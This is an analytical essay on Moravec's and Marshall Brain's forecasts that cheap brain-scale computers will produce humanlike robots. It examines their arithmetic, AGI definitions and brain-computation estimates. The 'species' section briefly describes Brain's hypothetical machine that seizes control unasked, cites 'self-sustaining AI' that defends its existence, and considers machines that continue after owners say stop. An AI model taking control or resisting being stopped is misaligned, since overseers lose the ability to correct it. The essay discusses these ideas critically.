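# Forecasts that robots with brain-scale computers will reach human-level intelligence

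## The claim that robots with brain-scale computers will become a second intelligent species

Since the 1970s, a handful of roboticists and technology writers have forecast that cheap computers will match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades. They argue that a capable robot body with such a computer will be able to do whatever people do. The American writer Marshall Brain (1961–2024) called these machines a "second intelligent species". Brain taught computer science at North Carolina State University, founded the website HowStuffWorks in 1998 and wrote mostly for general readers. The roboticist Hans Moravec (born 1948) had set out most of the technical argument a generation earlier. He worked on robots that could see, at Stanford University in the 1970s and then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

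Brain states the idea most plainly in his essay *Robotic Nation* (2003). He expected shops to sell a $1,000 home computer with the computing power and memory of a human brain, and manufacturers to "marry that computer with a humanoid robotic chassis like ASIMO", the walking robot that Honda was then advertising. The robot would also have a fuel cell and advanced AI software. He repeated the passage almost unchanged in his book *The Second Intelligent Species* (2015), subtitled *How Humans Will Become as Irrelevant as Cockroaches*.

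A writer for Salon (2003) pointed out that none of this was completely new, and named Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the forerunners. Both men had published books on the theme a few years earlier. The Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999) had already reported their view that growing computer power would leave humans facing replacement as a species.

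### Moravec and the shortage of computing power

Moravec's view grew out of his frustration with slow computers at Stanford, where he was trying to make a vehicle with a television camera drive itself through a cluttered space. His program followed objects from one image to the next and judged their distance by how far they shifted as the vehicle moved. It needed several minutes of computing for every frame, so he often had to wait hours to see whether a change had helped. He could not reasonably try ideas that would slow the program by another factor of ten or a hundred. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, concluded that the computers of the day were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought his colleagues had stopped mentioning the problem, partly because doing so might cost them their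 funding.

Moravec based much of his reasoning on an analogy with flight, which already appears in his draft *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). Birds and insects showed that flight was possible long before aeroplanes existed. Designers with weak engines struggled however well they understood lift, but a strong enough engine will get even a bad wing off the ground, and engineers can refine the wing afterwards. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote. He believed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed and that researchers lacked the computing power to run them. The analogy works if there is a crude version of thinking to improve, as there was a crude wing, and Moravec assumed there was.

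In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories. He estimated that a million of these small computers would equal one human, but a million dollars bought only a thousand. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, the same million dollars would buy the full million, or their equivalent in faster processors, by about 1986. After another 15 years, human-equivalent computing power would cost about as much as a pocket calculator.

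Moravec covered the other conditions in about a sentence each. He supposed that software would keep pace, since big computers make programming easier, and that a robot's sensors and effectors (the parts with which it acts on the world) would match human ones. He concluded that humans would be "outclassed", because such machines would cost less to make and maintain than people and could work as engineers on their own successors. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he described robots that reason like humans as, from one point of view, a "worthy successor" to humanity.

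### Operations per second, MIPS and Moore's law

A computer's speed in operations per second is the number of elementary steps, such as adding two numbers, comparing them or storing a result, that it completes each second. Moravec measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and explained in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that an instruction is a very basic task, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. The computers available to robotics researchers in the 1970s and 1980s ran at about 1 MIPS, and high-end desktop machines had reached about 1,000 MIPS by 1999. He estimated the human brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina. Marshall Brain's figure is ten times higher, at one quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, but he presented it only as what people think the brain can do and did not define an operation.

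That omission matters because operations differ in how much computation they involve. Engineers today usually rate hardware in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. In an example Brain himself gave, the processor in the first IBM PC of 1981 took about 80 clock ticks to multiply two small whole numbers, while a 2003 chip could multiply two longer floating-point numbers at every tick. Yet Brain (2015), in the chapter *Why is this happening?*, compared the floating-point ratings of graphics cards with the brain's quadrillion unspecified "operations" as though both were in the same unit.

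Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Brain stated it more loosely as a doubling of processor power every 18 to 24 months, although speed depends on more than the transistor count. Either way, the growth is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024 and take 15 years at 18 months each or 20 years at 24 months each, hence Brain's rule that computers become a thousand times more powerful every 15 or 20 years. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million and take 30 or 40 years.

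In 1999, Moravec also allowed thirty or forty years to close the gap between a typical personal computer and the brain, which he put at a millionfold. Yet he reported in the same passage that computer power at a given price had been doubling every year in the 1990s, a rate that would close the gap in 20 years. His 1998 paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, was bolder, forecasting 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. It plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy on a logarithmic graph, where each step up the scale multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a graph, but his curve bent upwards, which means growth was faster than exponential.

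The $1,000 price matters because Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the human brain. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason for anyone to tie one up imitating a single person when real people were plentiful and cheap. The argument therefore depends on the date of hardware parity, when a computer at a stated price reaches a stated brain estimate. Changing either the price or the estimate changes that date. The tenfold difference between Moravec's estimate and Brain's shifts it by five to seven years at the doubling speeds Brain assumed.

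### Brain's version

*Robotic Nation* begins at a McDonald's, where Brain's children ordered their food from a kiosk. He had also used a cash machine, an automated petrol pump and two self-service checkouts that day. He saw these machines as the first signs of a change that would put over half of American workers out of a job by 2055.

The essay's hardware forecast is a rough extrapolation. Brain projected that a home computer would perform about 10 trillion operations per second in 2020 and a thousand times as many in 2040. The 2040 figure, 10^16, is ten times his own figure for the brain, so by his numbers parity would come in the early 2030s. He nevertheless put it at 2040, and a few paragraphs later in the "2050 time frame". In the 2015 book he cut the 2020 projection to 1 trillion, which gives exactly one quadrillion, his figure for the brain, in 2040, though he added that combinations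 of processor and graphics chip had already passed 10 trillion.

The book adds the claim that these robots will be a second intelligent species. In the chapter *The Rise of the Second Intelligent Species*, Brain described a conscious machine, as capable as a human and aware of its rights, and gave three reasons why it would make people irrelevant. It would have access to everything there is to know. Its owners could copy it at will, whereas a human child takes 20 years to train. And every copy would keep improving as hardware got faster. He added that the improvement would speed up because the machine could experiment on duplicates of its own brain, which no human scientist can do. He predicted that later versions would regard people as people regard chimpanzees, then birds, then cockroaches.

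Brain thought intelligent robots were guaranteed because the human brain is an "existence proof" that matter can be intelligent. Engineers might copy the brain's wiring in artificial neurons, or they might find methods quite unlike the brain's, as they did for chess. This is a fair argument that intelligent robots are possible, at least for anyone who accepts that nothing in the brain is beyond engineering. It doesn't establish when they will arrive, and Brain's estimate in that chapter ranged widely, from perhaps 5 years to perhaps 30.

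The chapter also fits poorly with the next one. In this chapter, the first conscious machine is introduced at a press conference, and Brain's leading candidate to build it is Google, with its millions of computers. Such a machine would not need to be as cheap as $1,000 or have a body. In the next chapter, the new species arrives because inexpensive computers become as powerful as a brain and manufacturers put them in humanoid robots.

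### The argument in six premises

Neither author laid the case out formally. Put together from their texts, it runs as follows.

1. A human brain does the equivalent of N operations per second. Moravec put N at 10^14 instructions, Brain at 10^15 operations.
2. An affordable computer, at around $1,000, reaches N by year Y. Moravec's Y in 1998 was some year before 2030; Brain's was most often 2040.
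3. Software that uses this hardware to do what a brain does follows soon after.
4. Robot bodies with good enough sensors and limbs exist, or soon will.
5. Computer, software and body together perform at human level, in physical work as well as mental.
6. The result is a new species, which acts in the world on its own account, and no longer a tool.

Brain and Moravec spent most of their effort on the first two premises, which they could support with numbers. The third matters at least as much to the conclusion, but they gave it far less support. In the *Robotic Nation FAQ*, a set of replies to readers from about 2003 or 2004, Brain argued from chess that computers lost to people until they had enough processing power, and then winning was "trivial". But chess has fixed rules and a small board, unlike a task such as cleaning a hotel bathroom. Moravec was more careful. In *Rise of the Robots*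 he said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers had matched the whole brain. He saw no sign of such a skill, but in 1999 no robot's computer was anywhere near matching the brain.

Moravec and Marshall Brain agreed on the fourth premise. Moravec argued that industrial robots showed mechanical arms were already adequate for manual work, and that the obstacle was the artificial brain. Marshall Brain cited ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, as his example.

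### Robots that arrive before their brains

Comparing the dates Brain gives in *Robotic Nation*, its sequel, *Robots in 2015* (2003), the FAQ and the 2015 book reveals a gap in his account.

| Text | When a cheap computer matches a brain | When capable robots arrive |
|---|---|---|
| *Robotic Nation* | 2040 in one passage, the "2050 time frame" in another | On the market by 2025, taking jobs from about 2030 |
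| *Robots in 2015* | Getting close in "a decade or two", so 2013 to 2023 | Shelf-stocking robots in shops in 2015, millions of jobs lost over the next decade or two |
| *Robotic Nation FAQ* | 2030 to 2040 | From about 2030 |
| *Why is this happening?* | "Within 20 years or so" of 2015; also 2040 | As early as about 2030 |

In the main essay, the robots arrive a decade or two before the computers that are supposed to make them possible. An anonymous reader who posted the essay to Slashdot for the discussion *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003) listed robotic restaurants for 2030 and brain-scale computers for 2040 without commenting on the order.

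The robots Brain imagined for 2025 see, hear, move and handle things about as well as people. They cannot think creatively, but for flipping burgers that "did not matter". Moravec said explicitly that useful robots do not need a full human brain, and he thought 1,000 MIPS, about the power of a guppy's brain, enough to steer a cleaning or delivery machine through unfamiliar rooms. He attached a number to each stage, from 5,000 MIPS for a lizard-like robot to 100 million for a human-like one, and expected hardware to match the human brain before 2030 and a robot to match human intellect by 2040. Brain never said how much computing power his restaurant robots would need. His forecast about jobs therefore depends on machine vision and cheap bodies, and hardly at all on computers matching the brain. Whether humanoid robots are cleaning restaurants in 2030 will not settle whether brain-scale hardware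 brings human-level intelligence.

In *Robotic Nation*, Brain called image processing one of the main limits on robots and blamed this partly on software, because good algorithms did not exist yet. He expected significant progress on them over the next 20 years. But when he summed up his argument, he said robots simply lacked "brainpower", which Moore's law would supply. In the 2015 version of that sentence, he changed "brainpower" to "things like vision and general intelligence", but his solution was still that by 2030 there would be more silicon brainpower than anyone knew what to do with. More processing power will bring the missing algorithms only if premise 3 is true.

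## What would count as human-level, and as a species

Moravec and Brain both forecast machines that match people, but neither used one consistent definition of matching people. Both mix four claims: that a machine does intellectual tasks as well as people, does physical work as well as people, is conscious, and belongs to a species of its own. These properties can occur separately. A horse is probably conscious and certainly belongs to a species but can't do algebra, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone but is neither conscious nor a species.

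### How the forecasts slide from one claim to another

In 2003, Brain measured human-level ability by the work robots could do, most of it physical. The robots in *Robotic Nation* lay bricks, hang drywall and clean bathrooms without any creative thought. They are also merchandise. A restaurant pays about $10,000 for a robot that replaces three employees who each work six hours a day, and it recovers the price in four months. Senior managers at head office keep their jobs, so even in this scenario machines have not matched people at everything.

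Between 2003 and 2015, Brain's standard shifted from manual ability to understanding. In the 2015 version, the second intelligent species consists of "silicon chips and computer software". Its first member appears on talk shows and claims the same rights as a human, and Brain does not ask whether it could clean a bathroom. He does offer a test of sorts, which is to give a chimpanzee, a dolphin or a crow a tablet showing the route to Albuquerque and ask it to drive there, buying fuel and obeying traffic laws on the way. None of them could, even with human helpers or brain implants to make up for the dolphin's lack of hands, while a 16-year-old could do it easily. Because Brain discounts the missing hands, the test treats intelligence as a matter of understanding.

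He also assumed that consciousness would accompany human-level intelligence, perhaps through methods as unlike the brain's as those of chess programs. Anyone can check whether a chess program won its game, but he had no comparable way to check whether a machine is conscious. He could only point to a machine that talks and acts like a person.

Moravec expected a form of consciousness to appear before human-level reasoning. In *Rise of the Robots*, his third generation of robots, with the computing power of a monkey, simulate the house, the owner and themselves. If the owner asks why there are candles on the table, such a robot can reply that the owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. Moravec called this "a kind of consciousness". A tester could check whether a robot can model itself and report its reasons, but that would not show whether the robot feels anything.

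His fourth generation adds abstract reasoning and will outperform people "in any conceivable area of endeavor, intellectual or physical". The same article sets a much lower physical standard in its goal for 2040, a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities. A robot that could walk about and reason well but fumbled with shirt buttons would meet the 2040 goal but not the fourth-generation standard.

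The philosopher John Searle used the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" to distinguish capability from consciousness. *The Turing Trap* (2022) quotes him as saying that weak AI provides "a very powerful tool", while strong AI "really is a mind". Brain's burger-flipping robots of 2003 need only weak AI, but his machine of 2015 has to be strong AI.

### Definitions in surveys and laboratories

Most later definitions concern what a machine can do and leave out consciousness. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose a new term because they found "human-level intelligence" elusive and likely to put respondents off. Their definition implicitly includes physical work, since many professions consist of it. Müller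 and Bostrom later admitted that they had not made clear whether "most" meant most professions or the ones that most working people do.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, set a much higher bar for the same term. Their survey defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded only tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and they asked when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone used them for it. The definition requires machines to be cheaper than workers, the same condition that led Moravec to care about $1,000 computers, so a machine that outperformed every worker but cost ten times the wage would not qualify.

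Respondents may not have counted physical work such as plumbing under "every task", although the phrase ought to include it and the same survey asked separately about folding laundry and wiring a new house. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The typical forecast for it was about 70 years later, even though the two milestones are nearly the same. One explanation the survey team considered, but could not confirm, is that people pictured physical manipulation when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they dated full automation.

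Laboratories more often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with no mention of bodies, although much valuable work is physical. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, first published in 2023, leaves out physical tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) restates the scale's fourth level as performance that equals or beats the "99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks".

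In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues give the most detailed of the cognition-only definitions. They define an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". They adapted tests that psychologists give to people and scored AI systems in ten areas, including mathematics, memory and vision, each worth 10%. They left out motor skills and touch to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".

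That reason is weaker than it looks. Moravec argued that robots lacked the brain for manual work, not the arms. If he was right, handling a wet plate is largely a mental skill, and a test without motor skills omits part of what the brain does. The ten areas also include some partly physical skills, such as reaction time, finding one's way around and moving a mouse pointer.

The two DeepMind co-founders whose forecasts attract most attention also define AGI by cognition. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, defined it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, including creativity and long-term planning, and discussed robotics separately, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala,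 2026) reported the same usage later that year. Shane Legg told Google DeepMind: The Podcast in December 2025 that he calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can manage at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, up to developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

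*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition like Hassabis's isn't general, because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement. They find it puzzling that DeepMind's scale omits physical tasks, since these are no harder to turn into tests than mental ones. Moravec's forecast included physical work, so a machine that meets only a cognitive definition of AGI does not fulfil it.

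Some definitions require a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels for robots and reserves the top two for those that can take on a broad range of unfamiliar tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for a system that works across different tasks, surroundings and bodies, and learns what it lacks without being redesigned for each job.

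### A theorem prover and a house cleaner

Two cases show the differences: a system that proves major theorems but has no body, and a robot that can clean any house but can't hold a conversation. The theorem prover more or less exists already. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and the company's public model GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The cleaning robot does not exist. When leading language models steered a simulated humanoid in November 2026, none got any laundry into the washing machine, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

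The table assumes that neither machine has any other talent.

| Definition | Does physical work count? | Theorem prover | House cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's fourth generation | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Müller and Bostrom | Yes, by implication | Fails: covers one profession | Fails: covers a few |
| Grace and colleagues | Yes, though some respondents may have ignored it | Fails | Fails |
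| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | Fails | Fails |
| Shah and colleagues | No | Fails: too narrow | Fails: cleaning earns nothing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Fails: at most a few of ten areas | Fails: cannot use language |
| Hassabis | No | Fails: too narrow | Fails: cannot use language |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | Fails: few people prove theorems | Fails: most people can converse |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Yes | Fails | Passes, if it can also make coffee |

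Neither machine meets any of the broad definitions of human-level intelligence, but they lack different things. The prover could meet the definitions that cover only cognition by gaining more mental skills, without needing limbs. More mathematical ability would hardly help, because the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues tests mathematics only up to calculus. GPT-5, a model from 2025, already had full marks in mathematics on that scale, but it scored only 57% overall and zero for storing new memories.

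If "most professions" means the work that most people do, a robot that can clean is closer to Müller and Bostrom's threshold than a machine that can prove theorems, though still far from it. Marshall Brain guessed that robots able to clean hotels, shops, airports and restaurants would put five million Americans out of work, and far fewer people make a living from proving theorems.

The cleaning robot's inability to use language also counts against it less than the table suggests. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, instead thinks AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because a language model can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. His standard would include the chatbots of 2023 but exclude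 a robot that only cleans houses, even if it did so flawlessly.

Brain's forecast in *Robotic Nation* could remain unfulfilled even after AGI arrived, because a system without a body could meet Hassabis and Legg's criteria while hotels still employed human cleaners. Robots could also take over restaurants, as Brain predicted, without any of them being an AGI. None of the definitions in the table would show whether either kind of machine was conscious.

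### What the word "species" adds

Biologists disagree about what a species is. Ernst Mayr's well-known definition is a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Machines don't breed, so Brain's title is false by that definition. But biologists also sort bacteria, which don't mate, into species by descent and similarity. A looser reading, closer to what Brain had in mind, is that the machines could carry on without people. They would have to maintain themselves, reproduce and have goals of their own.

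A usable definition of self-maintenance comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe "self-sustaining AI" as AI that can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". They list it separately from AGI, as one of several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. That seems right, because weeds do something similar without any intelligence. The theorem prover depends on people for electricity and replacement chips, and the house cleaner may be able to plug itself in but still needs people to repair it.

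Brain wrote that an electronic consciousness "can easily clone itself", but in his example a corporation makes the copies. Copying a program also doesn't produce the computer each copy runs on, or the motors and battery each robot needs. To reproduce without people, robots would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories as well as the assembly lines. The claim that robots would be a species therefore depends on this physical work, however clever the software is. Moravec expected whole corporations with no human employees or investors, and those would meet the condition if they made robots and chips, though he still left people to write the laws that govern them.

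Goals are harder to test. Brain's machine of 2015 judges humanity's record, works out its own ethical system and, without being assigned the task, takes control to stop people damaging one another and the planet. Moravec's robot with the candles wants to please its owner because programmers built it that way. But a goal's origin can't settle whether it counts as the machine's own, since people's hunger and fear came from evolution. A more practical test is whether the machine keeps pursuing something when nobody has asked it to, or after its owner has told it to stop.

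Definitions of AGI rarely include this requirement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' approach leaves out autonomous agency and does not state whether performing on request is enough. OpenAI's charter does require autonomy, but a system can be highly autonomous while working on a task someone else chose, as a builder can be when working on a client's house.

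Machines that met all three conditions would still be an odd species, because software has no clear individuals. If a company runs a thousand identical copies of a program, they could be counted as a thousand machines or as one. Aspen groves are similarly hard to count, since many trunks can grow from a single root system, but an aspen can't be paused, restored from a backup or changed overnight by an update. Robot bodies only partly solve the problem, because the same program may control many of them, even though each has its own location and wear.

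Lineages are no clearer, because developers may train a new model from scratch on text that several older models wrote, some of them a competitor's, and it is hard to say which of these is the parent. Exact copies don't vary, so natural selection can't act on them unless something introduces differences. Brain's own account of the species' progress from version 2.0 to version 4.0 resembles the history of a product line more than a line of descent.

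Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder and now Microsoft's AI chief, was still using the word in 2024, when he told a TED audience that AI was best understood as something like a new "digital species". He asked them not to take the metaphor too literally. In a 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, he gave a measure of progress that doesn't involve biology. A machine passes if it can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

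The objection weakens Brain's argument more, because he relied on the biology. His comparison of people with chimpanzees and cockroaches assumes a rival creature with interests of its own, and greater ability does not give a machine such interests. A machine might still acquire goals that conflict with people's, but that claim needs evidence beyond calling the machine a species.

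## How many operations per second a brain is worth

The first premise depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which no instrument can measure directly. Neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, receive electrical pulses from other neurons through contacts called synapses, and now and then fire pulses of their own. They don't run instructions or multiply decimals, so forecasters have to convert their activity into computer operations. Some forecasters take a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, and scale up that computer's power to match the whole brain. Others count the brain's pulses and decide how many operations each one is equivalent to. Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^30 operations per second.

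### Moravec's retina method

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and his robot vision programs did something similar. A human retina has about 100 million neurons, which send their results to the brain through the optic nerve. Each of the nerve's roughly one million fibres carries signals about one small patch of the image. Moravec treated each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement.

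In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The retina makes about a million detections per image, one for each optic nerve fibre, and handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for a comparable detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10^9 instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second (100 million MIPS) for the whole brain.

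The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step. The philosopher Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces the factor to a ratio of weights in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the fullest review of such estimates. Moravec put the retina at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that, then rounded up. The rounding makes little difference, but the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's figure. With that estimate, the brain weighs only about 4,000 times as much as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12 operations per second.

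Scaling by neuron count lowers the estimate further, to 10^12 instructions per second, because the 1998 paper gives the brain 100 billion neurons, a thousand times as many as the retina. Moravec's figures work out to 10 instructions per second for each neuron in the retina but 1,000 for each neuron in the brain. He was in effect assuming that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much computation as the average retinal neuron.

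Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume rather than by number of neurons because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who commented on the paper in 1998, objected that volumes aren't comparable when tissues differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can shrink neurons without changing the total energy and materials used, so volume is a better guide to how much computing a piece of tissue does. Synapse counts support Moravec. According to the counts Carlsmith used, the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses as the retina, and scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. Across all the reasonable scaling factors, the same retina figure gives estimates from 10^12 to 10^15.

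The retina figure also leaves out some of what retinas do. Besides detecting edges and movement, they anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash fails to arrive, and adjust to changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to predict the pulses that real retinas send. Scaled up to a million optic fibres, two of these networks would need about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treated them as weak evidence for a higher number. Predicting every pulse is harder than finding edges. Nobody has yet shown that the networks need to be so large, but the gap between the figures shows how much the answer depends on what the computer has to reproduce.

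### From 10^12 to 10^14

Moravec reached 10^14 after two lower figures. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. A version of that calculation appears in the 1978 text of his essay on intelligent machines. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change state every thousandth of a second, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. He rated the laboratories' PDP-10 at about 8.5 million bits per second on the same measure and concluded that a brain was worth about a million PDP-10s, though the division gives nearly five million. At about 1 MIPS each, a million PDP-10s make 10^12 instructions per second.

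He checked this against vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second to a million-point image, while a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one. That makes the visual system 1.6 million times faster, a figure he cut to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. He also pointed out how much the comparison depended on the programming. Engineers who rewired the parts of a PDP-10 for this one task might need far fewer machines, "perhaps only one", while a program in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language, would need 10 to 100 times more.

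Moravec introduced the retina method in his book *Mind Children* (1988), where he multiplied the retina's 10^9 operations per second by 10,000 to get 10^13 for the whole brain. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he estimated that matching a retina would take one Cray 2, then among the fastest supercomputers in the world, and matching a brain would take ten thousand.

The factor of 10,000 is hard to explain. In 2004 Moravec said he had scaled by neuron count, but the neuron counts in his 1998 paper give only 1,000. He may have used a higher count for the brain. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, quoted a range of 10^10 to 10^12 neurons from a 1984 textbook, and the top of that range gives exactly 10,000. Or he may have chosen a compromise between 1,000 for neurons and 100,000 for volume, since 10,000 is their geometric mean. The second explanation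 seems more likely, because *Mind Children* already remarks that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, which would not matter if he were only counting neurons.

For the 1998 version he switched entirely to volume, and the estimate rose to 10^14. In 1988 he had expected a $10,000 computer to reach his brain estimate by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he expected a $1,000 computer to reach the new estimate, which was ten times higher, by about 2030, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed. He had a reason for each change, but the target now required a hundred times as much computing power per dollar, so the prediction's stable date isn't evidence that the brain estimate was sound.

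### The Deep Blue cross-check

Moravec thought chess supported his figure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of only one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue played about equally well.

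But the figure of one thirtieth comes from dividing Deep Blue's speed by the brain estimate, and nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov was using. If the brain could carry out 10^13 instructions per second, the same match would imply that he used about a third of it, and if it could carry out 10^16, about one part in 3,000. Either could seem plausible. The same paper puts people's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one part in 10^14 of the brain's supposed power. If people can be that inefficient at one unnatural task, there is no particular reason to expect an efficiency of one thirtieth at another, such as chess.

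The check also depends on how efficient Deep Blue's program was. A more efficient program would have played equally well with fewer instructions, and the same reasoning would then have given a lower estimate for Kasparov's brain. At most, the match counts against estimates below about 3 × 10^12, and only if one assumes that no more efficient program could have played as well.

Moravec also found an apparent match in memory. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which was the usual ratio in computers. But the figure of one byte per synapse was a guess. Moravec himself explained that computers kept to this ratio because it suited the people who bought them, so the ratio is weak evidence of how fast a brain computes.

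### Counting pulses at synapses

The main alternative to the retina method is to multiply the number of synapses by how often each one receives a pulse. Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 pulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. A Foresight Institute page on human-equivalent processing power uses upper limits of 100 billion neurons, 10,000 connections per neuron and 100 firings per second to get 10^17. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil also counted activity at the connections between neurons and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a range from Moravec's 10^14 to 10^17, the upper figure being for a computer that simulates every neuron individually.

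Marshall Brain's estimate of 10^15 operations per second falls in the middle of these figures, but he did not explain how he got it, so being in the middle is not evidence that it is right.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the firing rate. Carlsmith concluded that the average neuron probably fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, because most neurons are quiet most of the time. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^13 to 10^15 pulses reach synapses each second. The Foresight figure is at least a hundred times higher, largely because it multiplies maximums, and neurons do not all fire at their maximum rate at once.

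The brain's energy use gives a rough check on the firing rate. Merkle calculated that sending a pulse along one millimetre of nerve fibre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. If the brain can use 10 watts for this, its pulses can travel a combined distance of at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second. He guessed, from how quickly people recognise pictures, that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre. The brain could then manage at most about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second, a fifth of his own count. The result depends on that guess, but it does make the highest counts look doubtful.

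Merkle also ran a version of the retina method, with more frequent updates than Moravec's, and got 10^12 to 10^14. He was not surprised that this was lower than his synapse count. The retina method counts additions done by groups of cells, and each addition probably takes many synapse operations, so both numbers could be right.

### Simulating neurons, replacing tissue or matching behaviour

Much of the spread in estimates comes from asking computers to do different things. The most demanding is to simulate the brain's neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. It contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer convincingly but would probably make up a childhood memory that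 the diary never mentioned.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends heavily on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation listed levels from the activity of whole groups of neurons to the molecules inside each cell, with computing needs from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus favored a level between a network of spiking neurons and a model that includes the cell's metabolism, though people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

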